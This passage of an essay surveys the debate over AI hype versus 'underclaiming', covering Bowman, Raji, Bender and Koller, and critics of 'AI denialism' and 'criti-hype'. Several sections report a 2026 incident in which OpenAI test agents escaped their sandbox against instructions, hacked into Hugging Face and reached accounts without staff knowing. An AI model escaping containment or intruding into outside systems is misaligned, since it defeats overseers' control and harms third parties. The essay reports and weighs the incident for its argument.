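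The reasoning is valid and useful for addressing people who think the concerns are absurd, but it establishes rather little. All four concerns are about future systems, so even a perfect record of what language models could do in 2021 would not have settled them. Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a far more capable system would seek power. Accurate reporting is more useful for judging how soon such systems might arrive. Bowman makes this point when he warns against complacently treating the issue like "overpopulation on mars", a comparison made by the computer scientist Andrew Ng.

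The dilemma also leaves out people who do not know whether the concerns are sound. To address them, Bowman relies on the further premise that even a small risk of a global catastrophe warrants a dramatic response. Someone who rejects this premise could call the concerns unproven and see no reason to change the field's priorities. Some critics go further and say such warnings serve the AI industry.

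The other two arguments hold even if catastrophe is impossible. The credibility argument depends only on biased systems that are in use today, and the preparation argument depends only on systems good enough to change schools, law firms or policing. In that case, though, they support only the weaker conclusion that underclaiming is a fault. A person could still reasonably think that overclaiming does more damage, because it encourages companies to deploy systems that do not work.

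### Bowman's restatement for policymakers

ChatGPT brought lawmakers, journalists and scholars from many other fields into the discussion. Bowman wrote *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) for this wider audience while on sabbatical at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He now had a professional connection to the industry whose products he was describing, but he drew nearly all his evidence from earlier published work.

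Bowman went beyond his complaint about careless citation to give general advice about evidence, and thought that positive results on well-designed tests were much more reliable than negative ones. A failure may reflect only the wording of the request. For example, adding "think step by step" was enough to make some models solve whole categories of mathematical problems that they had otherwise failed. Single successes can also mislead, because a model may have memorised the answer or a demonstrator may have picked the best of many attempts.

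This makes sense if the question is whether a model can do something at all. One sound demonstration is enough to show that it can, whereas showing that it can't requires a search through many prompts and set-ups. An employer, however, needs to know whether the screener will work every time with the prompt the company actually uses, and failures are very informative about that. Bowman also acknowledged that language models had real weaknesses, apparently including the handling of negation, and that there was little basis for predicting when these would disappear.

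The preparation argument changed more. In 2021 Bowman had blamed researchers for describing known results badly. In 2023 he stressed that developers did not know what they had built. GPT-3 had been public for several months before people discovered that it gave better answers when it wrote out its reasoning. He compared investing in a larger model to buying a "mystery box", and warned that developers might be unable to control some risks adequately if they discovered them only after deployment. More careful citation would not solve this problem. Planners would have to allow for abilities that nobody had yet reported, and for progress to outpace experts' forecasts, as it had in a forecasting competition he described.

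### "AI denialism" and the objection to the label

Other writers made the objection outside the research literature, about journalists, commentators and the public. In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton described two camps in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, one holding that AI "is fake and sucks" and the other that it is "real and dangerous". Newton placed himself in the second.

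Several sceptics objected to the division. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a false dichotomy in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, since sceptics tend to document AI's risks and criticise people who play them down. Benjamin Riley proposed at least nine groups of sceptics in Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*. One of these groups does look at the evidence, since it consists of technical people who want to understand what the models can do and enjoy finding their faults. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted this group and said that the description fitted him.

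The political writer Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, distinguishes three kinds of "AI denialism" in the press:

- **AI is incompetent.** Mounk considers this plainly wrong, although he concedes that chatbots often invent a quotation when they cannot find the one he wants.
- **AI is only a stochastic parrot.** He replies that if chatbots can do in moments what took skilled people weeks, they will transform the world however they manage it.
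- **AI will have little economic effect.** He replies that companies and professions have to reorganise before a new technology makes them more productive, and that medicine, for example, is slow to change because of strict regulation and doctors' interest in keeping their jobs.

He ends with a version of the preparation argument, that the sooner people face up to AI, the more likely they are to be ready for it.

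The word "denialism" fits some of these claims better than others. A test can disprove the claim that models are incompetent. The parrot claim is partly about how models work, and Mounk accepts its technical premise that they predict what comes next. The economic claim is a forecast that an economist can defend while accepting every benchmark result, and Mounk himself says that the promised productivity gains have not yet appeared. He also overstates AI's abilities when he writes that it rivals "all but the most gifted humans" in most fields, a claim he supports with examples but no measurements.

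Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, argued in *The rise of AI denialism* (Big Think, December 2025) that people were calling AI's output "slop" and its growth a bubble because they could not bear the thought of losing their "cognitive supremacy" to machines. He said they were in denial, the first stage of grief. In a second version, *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk* (VentureBeat), he called the talk of a bubble "a societal defense mechanism". In both articles, he concluded that denial will leave society less prepared.

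Rosenberg's best evidence is about ability. GPT-5 got a perfect score at the 2025 world finals of a university programming contest and beat every human team, which is good evidence against the claim that AI cannot program. But whether there is a bubble depends on whether investors will get their money back, which the contest result does not show. He also cites surveys in which 85% of organisations had raised their spending on AI and 20% were already getting tangible value from it. Rising investment would be expected in a bubble too, and the second figure suggests that most organisations had yet to benefit.

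A more basic weakness of the psychological account is that people who fear something can still be right about it. Rosenberg therefore has to show that the critics are wrong before he can explain their error. Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* uses the same idea more cautiously. It calls its stages "mere typology" rather than a diagnosis, and acknowledges that real people do not stay inside such categories.

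Richard Stevens, a lawyer and a fellow of a Discovery Institute centre that promotes belief in human exceptionalism, answered Rosenberg in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*. Denialism, he writes, means rejecting established facts despite overwhelming evidence, while denial is a common reaction to unwelcome news. Rosenberg shifts from one term to the other. Rosenberg also names nobody who holds the views he attacks, so readers cannot check whether anyone does. Stevens calls the use of the label "poisoning the well" because it turns readers against the critics before they have heard the criticism. He would accept the label for someone who said that AI systems never improve.

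These objections are sound against Rosenberg but weaker against Mounk, who gives reasons against each of the three claims and quotes a *New Yorker* essayist who admitted that she had never used ChatGPT. The Philosophical Salon also names its targets, tracing denialism to Bender and Gebru. It says that the belief that language models do not work may have had some logic two years earlier but has become untenable. But their "stochastic parrots" paper is a poor source for that belief, since many of its warnings assume that the models are capable.

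Bowman's method avoids most of these problems because he quotes particular sentences and compares them with the results they cite. His credibility argument is also a reason not to use the label. Critics who have examined the evidence know they are not in denial, and telling them that they are gives them a reason to distrust the rest of the article.

### Missed benefits

The linguist Serge Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, is more sympathetic to underclaiming. His chapter is about using language models in public deliberation, where citizens discuss policy before a decision. He calls underclaiming a reasonable caution against exaggerated promises but, like Bowman, objects that it overlooks gradual improvement and gives too much weight to adversarial examples. He adds that it can lead people to miss the settings where the technology succeeds. As an example of improvement,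 he says Microsoft's 2018 claim of human parity in translation looked much more reasonable by 2025.

Missing those settings does a different kind of harm from the ones Bowman described, because people lose benefits they never try to obtain. One of Sharoff's examples is the "Habermas Machine", a language model that Google DeepMind trained to write statements that a divided group could agree on. In a study of 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. In another project, researchers judged that 92% to 96% of the sentences in a set of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying for readers such as migrants and people with intellectual disabilities. A language model can do much of that rewriting. Sharoff's chapter is part of the second project, so he has an interest in its success.

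The argument depends on the strength of the evidence for each benefit, and Sharoff reports some contrary evidence. Groups that used the Habermas Machine tended to move towards the majority's view. In a separate survey of 1,850 people in Germany, respondents were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI had a role in it.

Sharoff also disagrees with Bowman about catastrophic risk. He counts people who warn of an imminent threat from superintelligent AI among the overclaimers, alongside the companies that sell AI. Bowman had left open whether such warnings were exaggerated, and argued that this uncertainty was a reason to measure the systems accurately.

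## What the critics of hype reply

Critics of AI hype have mostly answered the general charge that they play down the technology, not Bowman's paper specifically, and the replies below do the same. Bowman did discuss his ideas with at least two researchers who have similar worries about hype. He thanks Emiel van Miltenburg, who has written on research standards in NLP, and Deborah Raji, who studies how AI systems fail in use, for helping him develop the argument.

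### Who has to prove what

The most basic reply is that anyone who says a machine can do something has to show it. Doubt is the default until then, and a sceptic who turns out to be wrong has made a different kind of mistake from a promoter who turns out to be wrong. A drug company likewise has to show that its drug works before selling it, and people don't accuse the regulator of underclaiming while it waits for the evidence.

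In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and two colleagues apply this principle to AI. They complain that the American standards agency NIST defines a "trustworthy" system mainly by how willing people are to use it. In their view, this makes the public responsible for trusting AI, when institutions should have to earn that trust by making their systems work reliably. They prefer the approach of the American medicines regulator, which does not assume that AI medical software performs well.

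The history of AI also gives reason for doubt. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) writes that since the 1950s the field has gone through several cycles of confident predictions and heavy investment, followed by disappointment and funding cuts. Self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions proved much harder to build than many people had expected.

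Bowman accepts much of this, since he thinks it is rational to be very sceptical of impressive benchmark scores. But the burden of proof only justifies saying that nobody has shown a model can do something. Anyone who claims that language models cannot do it also needs evidence, just as a regulator that refuses to license an untested drug would need evidence to call the drug useless. Bowman asks reviewers to hold negative claims to the same high standard as positive ones, even when the negative claims seem modest.

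Skeptics also have to revise their views when evidence contradicts them. ChatGPT came out the year after Mitchell listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved difficult. Someone who starts out doubtful should be able to say which result would change their mind.

The right starting assumption also depends on the decision. An employer choosing software to screen job applicants should assume that it does not work until somebody shows that it does. A company deciding how securely to confine a model during a test should assume that the model can escape until somebody shows that it cannot. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a "sandbox", a closed-off environment for testing, and reached the internet. They then used a previously unknown exploit to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New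 Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days.

### Systems that do not work

Raji and colleagues also argue that people's usual mistake is to assume that AI works, and they find this assumption among AI's critics as well as its promoters. AI ethics guidelines rarely mention that a system may not perform as advertised. Fairness researchers often look for the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy, which makes sense only if the system is accurate to begin with. Audits of hiring software mainly check whether it selects people from protected groups at a high enough rate, and seldom check whether it picks good employees.

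To show how often the assumption is wrong, Raji and colleagues started with a public list of more than 800 incidents and controversies. They kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a system sold as AI or as "data-driven" had reportedly done harm by failing. They sorted the failures into four types.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | No available data could support the prediction | Software that claims to detect criminality from a person's face |
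| Engineering failure | Developers design, build or test the system badly, or leave out safeguards | An Idaho formula for limiting disability assistance, whose makers had to throw out two thirds of their records |
| Failure after deployment | The system meets conditions or uses its developers did not plan for | Las Vegas police using unsuitable photos in almost half of their face-recognition searches |
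| Communication failure | Sellers exaggerate or misdescribe what the system does | An "AI" accounting service in which dozens of human accountants did most of the work |

One engineering failure they cite began in 2014, when the BBC found that international students in Britain were cheating on English tests by having other people sit them. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to look for the cheats. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable", leaving only 3% above suspicion. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, lacked the expertise to check these results and did not ask for an outside opinion at that stage. It began cancelling the visas of people whose tests ETS had called invalid.

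Experts later gave estimates of the error rate ranging from 1% to 30%. At those rates, between 340 and 10,000 of the roughly 34,000 invalid tests would have been wrongly classified. About 12,500 people appealed their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, only some of them by disproving the accusation. Raji and colleagues blame the design, which put far more effort into catching cheats than into protecting people who had not cheated.

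The critics make a strong case for testing whether a product works before debating its ethics, and this does not conflict with Bowman's argument. They name products and say how each one failed. Like Bowman, they cite Microsoft's claim of human parity in translation as an exaggeration.

They kept only cases in which a system had failed, though, so the 283 cases show that AI can go wrong in many serious ways but not what share of the systems in use do so. An adversarial test set has the same limitation.

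Few of the examples they describe involve language models. In one that does, Google answered a search about what to do during a seizure with a list of things *not* to do, because its language model had mishandled the negation. That was a dangerous error, but it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Citing these cases to show that language models do not work would repeat the mistake that Bowman found in papers citing Jia and Liang.

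Raji and colleagues also call the fear of losing control of AI "extremely premature", because a system has to work before it can work too well. The break-in at Hugging Face complicates this argument. Phillips (2026) notes in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that OpenAI's agents had explicit instructions to stay off the web. They failed to follow those instructions but succeeded at hacking. A system can therefore be dangerous because it is unreliable in one respect and highly capable in another.

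### Harm to people who never chose the system

Critics also point out that a bad system often harms people other than its buyer. Raji and colleagues open their paper with two such cases. Michigan's MIDAS program falsely flagged more than 20,000 unemployment benefit claims as fraudulent. Brian Russell, one of those accused, had to file for bankruptcy while supporting two young children, and the state took two years to clear him. RealPage, a tenant-screening service, wrongly reported that Davone Jackson had an arrest record. He lost his chance of low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a small motel room with his nine-year-old daughter.

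Branko Marcetic makes a similar argument about newer systems in *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026). He writes that exaggerated claims have encouraged armies and hospitals to use AI before it is ready, and that people who do not know the technology are more likely to accept its output when it is wrong.

Excessive doubt can harm strangers as well as deprive somebody of a useful tool, so people who are unsure should not lean towards doubt just because exaggeration can ruin strangers. If researchers wrongly say an employer's screening software is useless, and the employer stops listening to them as a result, the applicants are harmed. A capable system can also hurt people who never chose it. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and that the agents reached four accounts.

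The critics still have the better-documented cases. They can name Russell and Jackson, while Bowman names nobody who was harmed because a researcher understated what a model could do. This is partly because such harm is hard to trace, since a government may be unprepared for many reasons. But overclaiming has demonstrably hurt more people so far than underclaiming has.

This does not mean that underclaiming is the remedy. It would have helped Russell if Michigan had measured how often the program was wrong and had people check its accusations, but not if an expert had told the state that computers do not understand fraud.

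### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic accepts a company's inflated promises and turns them into warnings, which helps advertise the product. In one of his examples, which Raji and colleagues retell, some disinformation researchers believed technology companies' claims that recommendation software could control what people bought or how they voted, although it had little power to do either. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for profiling voters, but its product was barely better than chance at scoring their personalities.

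In a 2024 essay, which NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises, Vinsel also criticises academics who publicly condemn the harms of technology but then research fashionable inventions that few people use yet. He was the guest on VICE's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which applied his idea to talk of human extinction.

The argument intensified again in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at the company, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

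The left-wing author Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who say their product could end the human race are also saying that their work matters more than anything else and deserves enormous investment. He thinks Coxon and Hubinger sincerely believe the danger is real, and that this belief gives them a reason to keep building, because less careful people will build the technology if they do not.

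Others soon made similar arguments. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) warned that talk of an apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed. Roger McNamee, a former investor in Google and Facebook, said in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (October 2026) that the real dangers were errors, young people losing skills and, above all, a threat to the financial system.

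Leigh Phillips, who also writes for the left, replied to the general argument the day after Seymour's article appeared. He points out that there really is a wolf in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. He accepts that AI companies have promoted plenty of nonsense, but says that suspecting them of criti-hype is no substitute for looking at the evidence. Many of the people giving warnings do not work for AI companies, including Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has spoken of risks to the banking system. These independent warnings are good evidence that AI poses serious dangers, but they do little to support Hubinger's figure for extinction, since a banking crisis is very different from extinction.

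Ball's account of where the story came from is doubtful, because the industry may have spread the story but did not invent it. Seymour himself traces the argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bowman's paper cites Bostrom's articles on the subject from 2003 and 2012, and OpenAI was founded in 2015, partly because of such fears.

The evidence conflicts on whether the warnings are good for business. According to the caption to Seymour's article, they have not hurt it. But the business writer Scott Galloway (2026), in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, says that Coxon's resignation set off a "global panic", and links to a report that AI warnings had pushed down Nasdaq futures. A short fall in the market would not prove Seymour wrong, because investors may come back, but it is an odd result if the warnings are a sales pitch.

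Seymour has another argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. He writes that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Researchers may predict its behaviour well by treating it as if it had goals, but those apparent goals are only regularities in what it does. He accuses alarmists of mistaking such regularities for real inner goals, which could then produce further goals such as self-preservation.

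This is a reasonable challenge to stories in which an AI secretly plans to destroy humanity, but it is much less relevant to the events of July. If engineers can predict what agents will do by treating them as goal-seeking, they should design the sandbox on that basis, whatever is going on inside the model.

The charge of criti-hype, if made consistently, would also apply to some deflationary critics, including Bender and Gebru for their warning about extremist recruiters. Raji and colleagues call fears about machine-written misinformation credible, but complain that these fears often rest on hyped accounts of what language models can do. The only way to tell whether a warning is criti-hype is to test whether the system can do what the warning assumes.

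### Plainer words

Bender and Nanna Inie object to the words people ordinarily use about AI. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they write that a chatbot is not a friend, a tutor or an assistant, that it cannot "make up" facts or make "mistakes", and that it does not actually answer questions. They prefer the term "probabilistic automation systems", because words borrowed from human life can hide important limitations. On this view, someone who refuses to say that a chatbot "understands" is being accurate, not understating what it can do.

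A day later, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), two lawyers at the American privacy organisation EPIC, made a similar case in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*. They say that verbs such as "learn", "think" and "decide" are technically wrong, make the harms worse and let large companies control the debate about regulation. Saying that a chatbot lied to a customer makes the chatbot seem to be at fault, whereas people are more likely to blame the company if they say that its software gave the customer false information.

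Bender goes further and rejects the term "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy coined in a proposal, written with three colleagues, for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people use the term as if it named a coherent set of technologies, when it does not. She told *National Geographic* that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", according to UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

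*The AI Con*, Bender's book with Hanna, combines this objection with the argument about advertising. Phillips, who disagrees with the book, says it treats language models as elaborate autocomplete that regularly invents citations, and talk of existential risk as a scam. The book also covers more immediate matters. *Media*, Bender's list of her articles and interviews, lists magazine excerpts from the book about the hidden workers who make AI possible and about officials who use it to do their jobs badly.

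Bender and Inie are right that words can mislead, but their own wording can mislead too. Someone who types a question and gets a correct reply will take "it does not actually answer your questions" to be false. Bender and Inie probably mean that nobody is there to understand the question, which is a different point. "Elaborate autocomplete" is a fair description of how a model writes, but it can also mislead by making the model sound feeble. Whether a lack of understanding makes a model perform badly is a separate question. A sentence such as "the program produced the right text for 90 of 100 questions" neither treats the program as a person nor implies that it is useless.

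Bender's objection to the word "AI" also applies to some of the critics' own slogans. If the word does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, then "AI does not work" is as empty as "AI will change everything", and critics should name the system they mean. Bowman asks for nearly the same thing. He modelled his rule for reporting failures on the "Bender Rule", her earlier request that researchers name the languages they study.

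### Responses to the events of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in was a difficult case for critics, and they responded to it quite differently. Seymour was the most dismissive. Before his article came out, he wrote on X that AI risk was "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. He was less harsh in the article, where he accepts that the insiders are sincere. Nathan Robinson, who publishes the left-wing magazine *Current Affairs*, asked how AI could kill everyone on earth. That is a fair question about extinction, but a break-in can be serious without leading to it. His magazine made much the same point in *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, which said that AI clearly risked catastrophic harm whether or not it would wipe people out.

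Others disputed how impressive the attack was. Constantin reported that security researchers found it noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Perrigo's report of a previously unknown exploit can also be true, since an attacker can use one new technique in an otherwise clumsy operation. But the researchers' criticism is mainly about defence. If better security would have stopped the agents, Hugging Face and OpenAI have security problems to fix, but the agents still got in without anyone telling them to.

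In October, the journalist Eoin Higgins wrote in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly, and that they had followed a logical path to an outside server rather than really "cheating" or "hacking". He thought journalists and researchers had panicked because they were too ready to believe the industry's stories about powerful agents. His explanation reasonably shifts the blame to OpenAI, but it does not make the agents less capable, because finding a path into another company's server is an ability whether or not it is called hacking.

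The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a hugely popular account in which three "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account dangerously misleading because of its language, but he also said that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that developers needed to massively improve their testing and sandboxes. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Seth with approval and describes the story as a blend of good and bad material. Both Seth and Marcus corrected the wording without denying the event, as the best version of Bender and Inie's argument requires.

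Bender and Hanna were answering very large claims. In August 2026 Altman had announced that the world was already in "the Singularity", the supposed point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg had published long posts about "superhuman AI". In *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender and Hanna went through these texts to uncover the "core motivations" behind them. Looking for motives is a sensible way to read a manifesto, but it doesn't show what the models can do.

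### Interests on both sides

Everyone prominent in this dispute has something to gain. Apple, former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, and a public science agency supported Bowman's 2021 paper. He later joined Anthropic, which profits when people think its models are powerful. These ties are relevant, but they do not change the passages he quoted or the scores he compared, which anyone can look up.

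The companies' interests are more complicated than the theory of criti-hype suggests, because a company that wants investors to see its technology as powerful may also want to reassure lawmakers that it is harmless. Within days of the news about Hugging Face, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others signed an open letter urging the American government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Google added their names later, and Anthropic did not sign, as Perrigo notes. Safety advocates worry especially about open-weight models because users can sometimes remove their safeguards.

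Critics have interests too. Bender and Hanna have a book to sell, and the well-known sceptics would all be embarrassed to have been wrong in public for years. *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (2026), by the technology writer Ed Zitron, opens with an advertisement for his $70-a-year newsletter about what he calls the AI bubble. His subscribers presumably want to read that AI is a bubble. These interests don't make the sceptics wrong, any more than Anthropic's share of the market makes Bowman wrong.

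A motive is still relevant, because it affects how much a person's word is worth as evidence. Suppose a company would announce a "breakthrough" 90% of the time when its new model was very good and 90% of the time when it was not. The rule for updating a belief is:

odds after the announcement = odds before × (chance of the announcement if the model is good ÷ chance of it if the model is not)

Here the fraction is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, so the announcement doesn't change the odds and a listener should ignore it. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model must be bad, because the company was just as likely to announce a good one.

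Motives therefore matter most where nobody can check the claim. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is a personal judgement, so it is reasonable to ask what might have shaped it, including years of working among people who share his fears. Motives matter much less when outsiders can repeat a test. Microsoft had strong reasons to exaggerate how good its translation system was in 2018, but Läubli, Toral and their colleagues discredited the claim by analysing the company's own data.

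Some critics think the argument about accuracy is a distraction. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer are as hostile to the industry as other critics, but they consider it "dangerously inadequate" to keep calling AI a con or a bubble. A technology can do a great deal of political damage without being a fraud, and they point to governments relying on AI tools to revoke visas and to an AI jobs crisis.

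Ben Green (2026) offers a theory to support this view in *Deconstructing AI Hype*. He argues that hype is a problem because it entrenches the AI industry, concentrating money and power and leaving the public little say. In his view, hype would be a problem even if it described the technology correctly. He therefore wants critics to spend less effort teaching people how AI works and more building movements against the industry and undermining the legitimacy of those who promote it.

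Bowman's objection hardly applies to Green, who can accept every benchmark result and still oppose the companies. Green's argument also doesn't support the claim that the models are weak. His tactics carry a risk for critics who do make claims about ability. If they attack a promoter's legitimacy when they could have tested the promoter's claim, people who have seen the system work may decide that the critics had no answer.

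## Whether "it does not understand" means "it cannot do it"

Some definitions of "understand" leave open how well a language model will perform tasks such as translating a letter or explaining a contract. Yet when critics of hype say that models do not understand language, many readers conclude that the models must be bad at such tasks. That conclusion needs a further premise, which people have tried to supply with a definition of meaning, the fact that developers train models to predict text, and tests that particular models failed.

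### Bender and Koller's argument

The definition of meaning comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU is short for natural language understanding). Their paper grew out of a Twitter dispute in 2018 about whether a program can learn meaning from text alone. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, traces the dispute to a blog post and a response. The argument runs as follows:

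1. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth.
2. People use form for a purpose, which Bender and Koller call communicative intent. The intent concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" is talking about a real window.
3. Meaning is the relation between the two. In symbols, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use expression e to convey intent i.
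4. To understand an expression is to work out i from e.
5. A language model, as Bender and Koller define it, learns only by predicting text. Its training data contains a great many expressions and no intents.
6. The data therefore gives the model no way to learn which intents go with which expressions, so it cannot learn meaning.

Words also have a conventional meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next. Bender and Koller argue that a model cannot learn this meaning from form either, because conventional meaning also links words to things outside language, for instance through the conditions that would make a sentence true.

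They illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

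The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a catapult that fires coconuts, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in reply to similar messages. A is satisfied, but only because she assumes that the sender means something. Later, an angry bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus does not know what bears or sticks are and cannot help. A would have discovered the deception then if she had survived.

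Bender and Koller make the same point with computer code. The meaning of a Java program is what it does, so they imagine a model that was trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown any of it running. The model is then asked for a program's output. They agree that this test is unfair, and say that this is their point, since the training data leaves out what the model would need.

### What follows from the definitions

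If we accept the definitions, the conclusion holds for any system that learns only from form, however much text it gets. Bender and Koller let the octopus listen for as long as it likes. But they do not argue that the models don't work. They accept that such a system can learn "some reflection of meaning", such as which words are similar, and that this is very useful in practice. They also call large language models "undoubtedly useful" in their conference slides, which Bender reused for a University of Washington class (*Neural language models*).

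Bowman accepts the argument on these terms and points out that a translation program would then work without meaning even if it consulted a detailed internal model of the world for every sentence, as long as it had built that model from text. The definition concerns where the program's knowledge came from, but the quality of the translation depends on what that knowledge is like.

Bender and Koller come close to saying themselves that a system can do a task without understanding. They discuss translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. If such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, they write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest that it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. On that reading their argument still stands, but we can no longer infer that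 a system cannot translate because it does not understand.

Bowman's other qualification is that the argument supports no strong prediction about models that train on more than text prediction. Bender and Koller agree. They exempt systems trained on reading-comprehension questions, and they say that pictures, or conversations marked to show whether they succeeded, could supply some of the missing link to the world. Today's chatbots learn from human ratings of their answers, and many also learn from images. A rating gives the model some information about whether an answer gave the person what they wanted, so it resembles the marked conversations. Ratings may be weak evidence about intent, but the 2020 argument does not cover models trained this way, so anyone who says in 2026 that chatbots cannot learn meaning needs to explain why that evidence is not enough.

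### The failures that Bender and Koller expected

But Bowman's reading leaves out Bender and Koller's prediction about how text-only systems would behave. They wrote that such a system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because people keep thinking of new things to say. To keep up, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

This prediction follows from the definition of meaning only if a system without meaning can do no more than memorise or rely on resemblances between words. That is doubtful, because text also contains regularities that a system could learn as general rules and apply to new sentences.

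Bender and Koller tested GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on two examples. They gave it the bear problem and printed the first five answers without picking the best. One answer was that A should strap the sticks to her chest and run, and another was that she should place them over her head. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model that learns only to predict text.

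The arithmetic prediction was already wrong when the paper appeared at a conference in July 2020. Two months earlier, Brown, Mann and colleagues had introduced GPT-3, a pure language model in this sense, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. With some worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones. With no examples, it got about three quarters of the two-digit ones. Memorisation does not explain this well, since Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the three-digit additions and found fewer than 1% of them. But GPT-3 got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right, so it had not fully learned the rule for addition taught in schools.

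The other examples are harder to score. Chatbots now give usable advice about bears, but they have had the extra training that Bender and Koller exempted. Models have also become fairly good at predicting what a program will do. In *CRUXEval* (2024), Gu, Rozière and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the output of short functions in Python, another programming language, and it was right 81% of the time when it reasoned step by step. But GPT-4 had probably seen many programs alongside their results. Bender and Koller had already granted that such examples, which programmers write to test their code, could give a suitable learner partial access to meaning.

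Bender and Koller's general prediction still holds, because there is always a more sensitive test. For the same reason, it is little help in judging whether a model can do a particular job. They also wrote that memorised replies might earn high scores "in evaluations where perfection is not expected anyway". Most human work does not require perfection either, so a model whose lack of understanding would eventually become apparent to A might still do the work an employer wants done.

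### "Just autocomplete"

Calling a language model "just autocomplete" is based on how the model learned rather than what it learned. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) accepts that the models learn and write by prediction, but says the mistake is to treat the training objective as a full description of the system people use.

Such a description leaves out the tools and the later training, which changes the same network. When a model writes a command, the surrounding software can run it and add the result to the next prompt. Each step is still a prediction of text, but together the steps can search a database or repair a program. Lin therefore recommends that anyone describing what a model can do also state which tools it had and how the software chose among its possible outputs.

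Even without tools, the training objective does not obviously limit what a model can do. The text that a model learns to predict includes worked sums, proofs and chess games, and one way to predict the next line of a proof is to work out what follows. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given network has learned to do this or relies on something cruder, and calling it "autocomplete" does not settle the question.

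The training objective can still help predict where a model will make mistakes. McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood ought not to matter. When they had GPT-4 decode messages in a simple cipher, it got 51% right when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. A person who knew the cipher would be far less affected. This is the most defensible version of the autocomplete argument, and it supports predictions about which cases will be harder, but not the conclusion that the model cannot decode ciphers.

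Lin finds the same confusion in academic publishers' rules for authors. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science state that language models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin would replace this with a list of tasks and a measure of how reliably a given system does them. He is less persuasive when he objects to the association's statement that models can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". He thinks it encourages people to see the models as mere text generators, but the association is only saying that they can produce such content, which is true.

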